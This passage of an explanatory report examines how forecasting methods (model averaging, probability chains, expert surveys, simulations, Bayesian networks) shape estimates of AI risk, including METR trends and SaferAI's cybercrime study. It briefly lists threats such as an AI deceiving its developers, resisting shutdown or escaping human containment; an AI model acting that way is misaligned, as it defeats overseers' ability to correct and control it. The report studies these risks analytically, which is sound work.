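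The combined forecast did worse when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the combined forecast's 95% ranges. The ranges covered at least 95% of outcomes during waves in Louisiana and Michigan but were very wide. The worst week for the combined four-week forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models were more accurate.

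Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but at these times many models erred in the same direction. Some models assumed that current trends would continue, and only seven explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change. Still, predicting the last turn isn't enough reason to trust a model. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only at turning points can reward those that regularly predict dramatic changes, including ones that never happen.

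Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with errors about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, errors were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mainly because their models underestimated how much deaths might rise.

### Keeping or removing the disagreement

Epidemic forecasters also have to decide whether a combined range should preserve the disagreement between models. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the linear pool with *quantile averaging*, which averages the models' medians, then their 95th percentiles, and so on.

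Suppose two models forecast bell curves for the number of cases, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Both methods give a mean of 110. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 12.7, while quantile averaging gives a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5. The difference would be larger in the earlier example of three models of yearly damage from AI misuse. If their forecasts were bell curves, quantile averaging would reduce the combined standard deviation from $24 million to $11.5 million.

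Quantile averaging assumes that disagreement between models is noise around one shared forecast, while the linear pool assumes that the models are competing alternatives. Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing the method whose assumption fits the models, especially when no outcomes are available to test the choice. The linear pool's forecast is too wide if the models are well calibrated but differ, though the extra width can help if each model is overconfident.

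Howerton and colleagues also point out that some forecasts cannot be tested fairly, because a projection may assume one vaccination policy and governments may choose another. Many AI forecasts have the same problem, because they assume a developer will release a system with certain safeguards.

### Which conditions hold for AI risk?

Combining weather models worked well partly because forecasters had many outcomes to learn from. Each day brought new measurements from many places, so 25 days were enough to estimate five weights. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. For more common harms, such as online fraud, a public forecast hub could collect predictions and compare them with a simple baseline, but only if someone kept a reliable record of when AI was involved.

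The methods also work better when the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is fairly stable. The physical laws that govern weather don't change, although the Washington ensemble changed several times a year and needed regular retraining. Epidemics are less stable because people change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the forecasts. AI risk is probably even less stable. Jackson and colleagues note that new systems can suddenly change the risks, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Forecast weights based on one generation of AI systems may therefore be wrong for the next.

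Variety among models is the condition researchers can do most to create. Jackson and colleagues compare two different approaches to AI risk. One follows an attack step by step, while the other uses a network of causes to estimate whether a threat will cross a set limit. Both rely heavily on expert estimates, so their errors may be related. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions agree. The weather and epidemic results suggest that the increase should be modest unless we have good reason to think the models' errors are independent.

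Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk resemble earthquake and reactor studies more than weather forecasts, because there are few outcomes to check them against and the systems keep changing. Analysts can still average the models' forecasts, but they have little basis for claiming that the resulting range is well calibrated. The more useful practices to borrow are showing each branch and its weight, checking whether a decision holds up under other reasonable assumptions, and leaving a safety margin for dangers that no model includes.

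## How much do AI forecasts change with the model's structure?

Changing the structure of a forecasting model can move an AI forecast well outside the original model's range. Three trend lines through the same record of AI progress imply that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. The same 42 survey responses about AI catastrophe give a probability from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on how an analyst combines them.

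### The pace of AI progress

Most forecasts of AI harm start from an assumption about what AI systems will be able to do. METR summarises a system's ability with a *time horizon*, the length of task that the system completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives each system tasks of many lengths, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

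Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a doubling time can describe their pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each based on data starting in a different year. The last column below shows how long it would take, at each rate, to go from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to one working month (160 hours).

| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth in one year | From one-day to one-month tasks |
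|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.3 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.6 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.1 years |

METR's interval for the doubling time in the middle fit runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times in a year. The other two fits fall outside it. The interval shows how precisely the data since 2023 determine the doubling time, assuming one steady trend describes those years. It doesn't cover the possibility that the trend changed in 2024 or will change next year.

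The gap also widens with time. Over two years, the slowest fit implies 13-fold growth and the fastest implies nearly 300-fold growth.

Every system in the 2024 fit is also in the other two, so the three fits are not independent measurements. The disagreement is over how useful the older systems are for forecasting. Forecasters who use the whole series assume that progress has a stable long-run pace and that recent years may have been unusually fast. Those who start in 2024 assume that the earlier pace no longer applies, and they have fewer systems to base the estimate on.

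The choice of tasks also matters. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the data since 2023, or growth of 4.6 times a year. The new set shortened the doubling time to 131 days, but the estimate for the whole series hardly changed.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, suggests that the trend will include a slowdown, which none of the three trend lines allows for. It attributes the fast pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total budget for long once its share is large. If the horizon grew for one year at the fastest of METR's three rates and then for one year at the slowest, it would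 grow 62-fold over the two years.

### Measuring systems that pass most of the tests

The time horizons also depend on a model, the curve that METR fits to each system's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the horizon estimates are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as AI systems succeed at more of the tasks. It discusses a mistake in regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Correcting the mistake reduced the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

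Estimates for newer systems are more sensitive to this kind of change because METR has to extend the curve further beyond the tasks it has. Suppose a system completes 80% of four-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1, and there are few longer tasks to test it on. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, they become even after two doublings, which gives a horizon of 16 hours. If the odds fall by only 45% with each doubling, the horizon is 20 hours. For an older system that completes 60% of four-hour tasks, the same two rates give horizons of 6.0 and 6.4 hours.

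The correction changes the estimated pace of progress less than it changes the horizons. Lowering a horizon by 20% is equivalent to losing about one month of progress at the fastest of the three rates, and two months at the slowest. If the correction affected only the last system in a two-year series, an 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days. The choice of starting year changes the doubling time much more.

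METR acknowledges that even its new set has relatively few tasks that the latest systems cannot complete, and it is working on measuring more capable systems. More of these harder tasks would let METR rely less on the shape of the curve, but it still would not know whether the recent trend will last.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

A forecast of AI capability does not cover what will happen once people have built the systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed both in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

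| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that are safe to deploy are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
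| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the probabilities of the steps can produce that increase. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each step can therefore reach a much higher overall estimate.

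Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the steps depend on one another, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. But this is hard. By the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which dangerous systems have already caused enormous damage, and estimate how likely people are to regain control in that world.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that the chain makes catastrophe look unlikely by suggesting that it requires six things to go wrong. Like the concerned forecasters in the two-group study, he thinks that many things have to go right to avoid it. The two framings can give different answers because people may avoid probabilities close to 100%. If the right figure for each of six steps is 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80% each time will get 26%. If survival were split into six steps instead,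 the same caution would make survival look too unlikely.

### One survey, several answers

In 2022, a health economist used an adapted version of Carlsmith's chain to argue that the risk was probably lower than most people concerned about AI believed. The essay was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The economist surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. The questions assumed that people would invent human-level AI, and distinguished catastrophes caused by an AI that people could not control from those caused by deliberate misuse.

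Multiplying the typical answers to each question gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The economist then had a computer repeat the calculation 5,000 times, each time using a randomly chosen respondent's answer to each question. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that we shouldn't be surprised that we haven't found alien civilisations.

About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across all the results.

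The results pile up at the low end because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a very low answer at another. Suppose a chain has three steps, and at each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. If the computer draws 90% at every step, the product is 73%. Drawing 10% once lowers it to 8%, and drawing it twice lowers it to 0.9%. Half of all results are below 1%, even though the mean is 12.5%. Almost three quarters of that mean comes from the one result in eight where all three answers are 90%.

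Drawing the steps at random doesn't change the mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the steps are drawn independently. A commenter on the essay pointed this out, and the economist confirmed that multiplying the mean answers gave 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 results. About half of the original 18.7% therefore disappears when the analyst uses ordinary means for the steps instead of geometric means of odds. The rest of the fall to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean of odds to summarise the results.

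Mixing respondents' answers across steps can also lower the forecast. Another commenter imagined two forecasters, one who gives 10% at each of six steps and one who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives a mean of only 2.6%, because nearly every draw includes some of the low answers. But if one forecaster is generally optimistic and the other generally pessimistic, we should not expect the truth to match one of them on some steps and the other on the rest.

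The economist replied that the answers in the survey were mostly only weakly related across steps, apart from those on how hard it would be to make AI safe. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together provided a more direct test:

| Treatment of the answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

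Some respondents skipped questions, so the two rows aren't perfectly comparable, but keeping the answers together nearly doubles the mean. The economist accepted that the method might lower the result by about half. The choice between the two kinds of average matters more, changing the answer by a factor of six to eight.

If one of the sampled results is correct, the mean is the right summary, as it is for rival models. About 5% of the results put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more. These alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The economist thought that either average could be defended, and that the spread of the results mattered more than any single figure.

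A commenter questioned what that spread represents. One respondent might give a 50% chance of catastrophe because they think the outcome depends on chance, and another because they don't know whether making AI safe is very easy or nearly impossible. Both would write the same number in the survey, so their answers cannot show how far research could reduce the uncertainty.

The survey was more useful for finding where people disagreed. The self-described experts gave roughly a three-in-four chance that humanity would fail to contain an AI trying to take power, while the others said the chance was about even. This question accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. It was also one of the best for separating low-risk simulated worlds from high-risk ones.

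The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers. When the economist removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Merging some of the steps, in case they were too closely linked to count separately, made the lowest results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. All these tests kept the assumption that a catastrophe requires a series of things to go wrong.

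### Making the forecast a race

The economist examined that structure in a second essay, for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Carlsmith's chain covers whether each step will happen by 2070, but not when, or whether researchers will find a way to make AI safe before the dangerous steps are complete. The second model forecasts whether a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, a solution to the problem of making AI safe, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war will come first.

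The economist used the same survey and fixed the probability of each step at its average, so that only the new structure could change the result. For each run, the computer drew dates at random from the respondents' answers and checked which event came first. The estimated risk from uncontrolled AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

A model that used only the median dates would have missed the possibility that a safety solution arrives before a catastrophe. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, if one happened at all, and a safety solution in 2060, so the solution would always arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and a model that draws from the full range of dates includes the cases in which they are right.

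Delay also lowers the risk in the race model, which it can't do in a chain without dates. If people invented human-level AI in 2070 rather than 2024, the risk would be about half as large, because researchers would have longer to find a solution. Each year of delay reduces the risk by around 0.1 percentage points. The economist had little confidence in this last figure, because the model assumes that researchers lack time, when they could instead lack money or expertise.

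Part of the reduction in AI risk came from runs in which another disaster happened first. The model also treats the safety solution as a single event that removes all risk from uncontrolled AI. Respondents who gave a low probability of catastrophe may already have factored in the chance that researchers would solve the problem in time. If so, subtracting it again makes the risk estimate too low.

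Other structural changes would raise the estimate. Carlsmith's chain treats powerful AI as one problem that people either contain or don't, but there may be many systems to contain, built by different developers over many years. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%, but if the same underlying weakness decided the outcome for all ten, the chance would stay at 5%. A forecaster could agree with every number in the original chain and still not know which of these figures to use.

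### Layers of protection that depend on each other

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from survival instead of catastrophe. It describes four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

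Grossi uses this model to show how much the answer depends on how the analyst defines the layers. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems. Those systems have to be trustworthy, so they could not provide oversight if the third layer, giving AI safe goals, has failed. Grossi divides oversight equally between methods that need trustworthy AI and methods that don't. If the third layer fails, only the second kind remains, and the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%. Some oversight might also depend on a research ban, and that dependence would reduce the chance further. Humanity may also have routes to survival that nobody has thought of.

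| Structure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each with a 50% chance of failing | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight depends on trustworthy AI | 9.4% |
| A third of oversight depends on trustworthy AI and a third on a research ban | 10.4% |
| Four original layers plus one unknown layer | 3.1% |
| Four original layers plus four unknown layers | 0.39% |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest, though every row uses the same rule of splitting probability evenly between options when there is no reason to prefer one. The first change, from 6.25% to 9.4%, is an increase of 50%, not roughly 33% as Grossi states.

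These calculations are better evidence against splitting probabilities evenly than for a risk above 6.25%. The original model already uses the chance that oversight works if the third layer has failed. Someone who had thought carefully about that situation before answering 50% would already have excluded any oversight that needs trustworthy AI, and wouldn't need to reduce the figure again. Grossi's correction applies to people who answer 50% because they have no idea. Their answer depends on how many options somebody happened to list, and Grossi acknowledges that the principle behind it is controversial.

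Grossi's other objection, that trying to put one layer in place can weaken another, applies even if the probabilities are carefully chosen. Suppose an alarming incident leads governments to restrict AI research, and funding disappears. If someone builds a powerful system anyway, safety researchers may have only outdated methods for controlling it. The model makes no distinction between a failed ban and one that nobody attempted, although oversight may have a better chance without an earlier attempt. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led countries to cut back on research that might have produced safer reactors.

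A model could split "no ban" into two branches, one for a failed attempt and one for no attempt. The analyst would then need separate probabilities for everything that follows each branch. Each extra branch makes the structure more realistic but adds questions that forecasters have little evidence to answer.

*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the four survival stories partly neglect futures with many different superhuman AI systems. It argues that leaving out routes to survival could make the estimated risk too high. Models that list routes to catastrophe instead tend to give lower bounds on the risk. If the listed probabilities are right, an analyst who builds both kinds of model can see how far apart the upper and lower bounds are.

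### Precise answers from one structure

Jackson and colleagues note that analysts of AI catastrophe usually express doubt about a model's structure through discussion or a set of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. A risk assessment posted as a preprint in June 2026 gives probability ranges to its inputs but uses a single model structure.

The assessment estimates the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It lists six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers or resists being switched off, and gives each a starting probability. Two or three safeguards stand in the way of each threat, each with its own chance of failing. The model multiplies along each path and adds up the six results:

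chance of losing control = Σ (chance of threat × chance that every safeguard against it fails)

A computer drew values for all the inputs 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. That range is much narrower than the spread of expert answers to the same question in one survey, which ran from 10% to 80% according to the preprint.

The range is narrow mostly because the computer drew every input independently, so a high value for one threat was usually offset by a low value for another, and the differences largely cancelled out. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one threat may well be too optimistic about all of them. In the assessment, moving only the six starting probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raised the result from 8.2% to 17.9%. Moving all the safeguards' failure rates at the same time would widen this to between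 4% and 30%. Those figures are extremes rather than a 90% range, but they come from the same inputs. Many of the inputs are themselves guesses because, according to the notes, the cited source often gives no direct figure.

The model also assumes the safeguards fail independently. With every input at its central value, the formula gives a total risk of 12.4%. The total would be 38% if the safeguards against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow. The preprint warns that linked failures could raise the risk, but its 90% range does not account for them.

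The severity estimate looks even more precise. The assessment rates six possible consequences of losing control, such as infrastructure collapse or human extinction, between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale, but reports an expected severity of 1.85, with a 90% range of 1.75 to 1.96. According to the preprint, this is the severity to expect if people do lose control, and it suggests that safeguards would limit the damage in most cases.

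The formula does not match that description because it multiplies each consequence by the chance of losing control. Most of the apparent mildness therefore comes from the 87% chance that control is not lost. Without that multiplication, the central inputs give a severity of 14.1, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds six consequences that could overlap. Multiplying 14.1 by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published figure. All 1,000 runs used the same formula, so readers could not detect the problem from the width of the range.

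## How does expert disagreement pass through a model of AI misuse?

How much expert disagreement reaches a risk model's final estimate depends on when the analyst combines the experts' answers. Averaging the answers to each question before the calculation removes most of the disagreement, while running the calculation separately for each expert and then combining the results preserves it. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, used the second approach in the cybercrime study that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025.

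### From test scores to yearly damage

The study splits the attempts in SaferAI's basic formula for expected harm into two factors, which makes four in all:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model counts attackers and attempts separately, which distinguishes an AI system that draws in new criminals from one that helps existing criminals work faster. The chance of success is the product of the chances of several steps. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods by 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

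Nobody has good data on how much a given AI system changes these factors, so the study uses scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, experts imagined an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but usually failed at harder ones, and estimated what would happen if the attackers had it.

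Human experts did this for only one of the study's scenarios. In it, a criminal group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals and locks its data, and demands a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They asked each expert for 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered alone again.

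The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each final estimate. For numbers of attackers and sums of money, the mean of that distribution is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If an expert's distribution runs from 50 to 400 attackers and 100 is the most likely number, its mean is about 142. Averaging only the experts' most likely numbers would miss the difference between 100 and 142, which is one reason the researchers used full distributions.

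### Why the order matters

Each run of the simulation picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results form a linear pool, which is a mixture of the nine experts' complete forecasts, each with a weight of one ninth.

Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert gives each step a 0.8 chance of success, and another gives each step a 0.2 chance.

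| Treatment of the answers | Possible results | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's answers, then average | 0.64, 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Pick an expert at random for each step | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the experts' answers at each step first gives 0.5 for both steps, and multiplying these gives 0.25. This hides the fact that one expert thinks the attack is 16 times as likely to succeed as the other does. The mean is also too low if one of the two experts is right, as with the mixed survey answers about AI catastrophe. The gap of 0.09 is the covariance between the experts' answers to the two questions.

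If one expert had instead given 0.8 for the first step and 0.2 for the second, and the other expert had given the reverse, each would put the probability of the whole attack at 0.16. Averaging the experts' answers for each step before multiplying would still give 0.25, which is now too high. Only multiplying each expert's own answers before averaging gives different results for the two cases.

The gap between the two methods can widen when experts also disagree about quantities, such as the number of attempts. Suppose the expert who gives each of the two steps a probability of 0.8 also expects 1,000 attempts a year, and the one who gives each step 0.2 expects 100. Their forecasts are then 640 and 4 successful attacks a year. Averaging these forecasts gives 322, but averaging each input first gives about 138.

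Even when the experts are kept separate, the simulation can miss links between the steps in a single expert's uncertainty. An expert who writes 0.5 for both steps may think that 0.8 for both and 0.2 for both are equally likely, depending on how useful AI turns out to be. The expert's forecast for the attack should then be 0.34, but the simulation would average 0.25 because it draws the steps from separate distributions. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge in a later post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. They have not modelled the links because experts would have to estimate their strength too, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

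### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities changed little.

Part of this pattern may come from the scales, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. That limit also affects the damage estimate. If a step already succeeds half the time, raising its probability can at most double the total, while a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers changes the total tenfold. The growth in disagreement as tasks get harder would make sense if experts struggle to infer real-world abilities from a puzzle that no AI system has yet solved. Some experts told the researchers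 that a test task had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group, as one might expect from people who know that equally informed peers disagree with them. The rank correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group mean averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident or may know something the others don't, and no outcomes exist to show which is true.

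Two experts gave answers that look more like mistakes than insight. One estimated a factor at a third of the no-AI baseline, and the other gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of difficulty. Equal weighting gives these answers as much influence in the mixture as the most careful ones.

In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the experts' combined distribution was higher than three quarters of the simulated results because a minority of very high results pulled it up. Those results may come from one or two experts who expect far more damage than the rest, or from most experts thinking that very high damage is possible but unlikely. An analyst can tell which by labelling each simulated result with the expert whose estimates produced it and splitting the variance into within-expert and between-expert parts.

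The researchers measured each factor's contribution to the total spread by holding it at a known value and seeing how much the distribution of damage changed. All four factors contributed to a similar degree, so better data on any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty in place. Although the experts disagreed much more about quantities, the chance of success can contribute as much because it combines several steps, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The finding also covers all nine scenarios in the study, eight of which had no human estimates of the effect of AI.

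### Experts played by a language model

One scenario can take human experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, including the leader of a team that companies hire to attack their own systems. Each simulated expert analysed the test task, proposed a range, checked it for signs of over- or under-confidence and gave a final estimate. The researchers used one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates.

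They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and compared the answers with those of the nine people:

| Measure | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Chance that a step succeeds | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Spread within the group | Smaller |
| Increase in total damage due to AI | Lower, in places by more than a factor of ten |

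The total did not match as closely as the probabilities did, because errors in the quantities multiply. If two of the three quantities are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of about 11, even when every probability is right.

It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. The simulated experts reasonably doubted that an AI system good at hacking puzzles would be equally useful in a real attack. In an earlier test, their estimates resembled those of the more cautious of two groups of human experts. But they sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which was inconsistent because the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. Human experts were more consistent, but seeing all the tasks together may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers.

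The smaller spread among the simulated experts is weak evidence of agreement, because all five were the same language model with different instructions and are likely to share errors. Human experts also became less certain about extreme damage as the imagined AI system became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. Replacing people with simulated experts could therefore remove uncertainty about extreme damage from the most capable systems, where the human experts were least certain.

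Narrow ranges can change the direction of a result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. In the earlier example of 50 to 400 attackers, changing the range to 75 to 125 lowers the mean from 142 to 100, even though the most likely number is still 100.

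For current AI, the study used the best test results available in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI coding agent running o3 had scored 12.5% on BountyBench. Newer systems have since overtaken both. A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that one could learn much from test scores about the likely impact of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers agreed that relying on two tests was probably their main limitation, and said they were adding more realistic attack exercises, incident records and analysis of AI systems' transcripts.

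No one has yet tested the simulated experts against real outcomes. In their report on the 2026 workshop, Jackson and colleagues call this a key unresolved problem. They add that human experts disagree so much on these topics that matching them proves little. As a research priority, they list comparing different language models ahead of comparing different instructions. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their study.

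### Nine scenarios, one structure

The study's nine forecasting models each cover a different kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, so they are not competing models of the same scenario. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, adds a scenario that SaferAI did not model, in which AI might help attackers build self-spreading malware like WannaCry and NotPetya. It also notes that few published models explain how AI hacking abilities might lead to harm, so competing models of a single scenario are even rarer.

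The disagreement in SaferAI's ransomware forecast is therefore about inputs. All nine experts started from the same estimates of damage without AI, and their answers went through the same steps and formula. One expert reviewed those baseline estimates. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert will notice a badly wrong number, but reviewing the numbers may not reveal a cause missing from the model.

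The commenter on SaferAI's post thought that the formula left out several important causes. Criminals may launch many more attacks if the early ones are profitable, companies may spend more on defence as their losses rise, and the easiest targets may run out. Experts could take all of this into account if they forecast the total damage directly, but they can't do so through the formula. The commenter argued that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure, and that asking them only about the steps hides this.

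The researchers replied that experts who forecast the total may each have a different attack in mind. Narrow questions make it more likely that they all estimate the same thing, and older studies of expert judgement suggest that such questions produce better estimates. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what to defend. The researchers conceded that the gain in accuracy might be lost when the model combines the answers.

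Asking each expert to estimate both the individual steps and the total damage would help resolve this. If an expert's answers about the steps imply $10 million of yearly damage but they forecast $100 million directly, they have either made a mistake or don't accept the model's structure, and a short conversation could establish which. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

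### A network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different structure for a different decision, which is whether an AI system has crossed the line between tolerable and intolerable risk. Most of the company thresholds it reviews describe what an AI system can do, often in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift", and few include a number. One exception is the AI company Magic, whose thresholds include a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

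Jackson and colleagues propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. Given new evidence about one variable, such as a test result or an incident, the network updates the probabilities of the others. They illustrate the approach with phishing, breaking down the ways AI could help attackers into measurable variables.

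SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but simplified ones that follow one chain of steps to an estimate of damage. They can't give the probability that one step succeeds given that another has failed. They also leave out how defenders might respond to AI. The network for thresholds can include defences as variables, so it can represent a company that both trains its staff to spot phishing and filters their email.

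These additions require many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts can disagree about each one. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

The order of averaging can also change whether a risk is judged tolerable. In the two-step example, suppose a regulator regards any chance of success above 0.30 as intolerable. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 0.25, below the threshold. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 0.34, above the threshold. Multiplying first also reveals that one expert puts the risk far above the threshold and the other far below.

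Phishing would be a good scenario for trying both approaches, since each team has already studied it. The teams would have to agree on the attackers, targets, AI system and period, and make both models produce the same quantity. SaferAI's simulation could give the share of results above a damage threshold, but this would be the probability that *expected* damage, rather than actual damage, exceeds the threshold. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cause $1 billion in damage. Its expected damage is $100 million, which is below a $500 million threshold, but there is a 10% chance that the actual damage will exceed that threshold.

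If the same experts supplied the inputs to both models, the teams could separate disagreement about numbers from disagreement about structure. An invented result for expected yearly damage might look like this:

| Expert | Attack chain | Network with defences |
|---|---|---|
| A | $640 million | $320 million |
| B | $40 million | $20 million |

The experts' forecasts differ by a factor of 16 within each column, while changing the model's structure changes the forecasts in each row by a factor of only two. More research on the inputs would therefore reduce the overall uncertainty most. But if the threshold is $500 million, Expert A's forecast is above it in the attack chain, and no expert's forecast is above it in the network. To settle whether the system has crossed that threshold, the teams would first need to find out how well the defences work.

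## What does it show when many language models give similar risk estimates?

When many language models give similar estimates of a risk, the most likely explanation is that they learned from similar material. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about the risk than the same agreement among independent forecasters would be. On questions with known answers, language models often make the same mistakes, and a panel of nine can be only about as informative as two independent judges.

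### One question, 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in a survey. The question sets no deadline. Each model gave a best estimate, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked every model at each reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort, and repeated each query five times.

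| | Language models | AI researchers |
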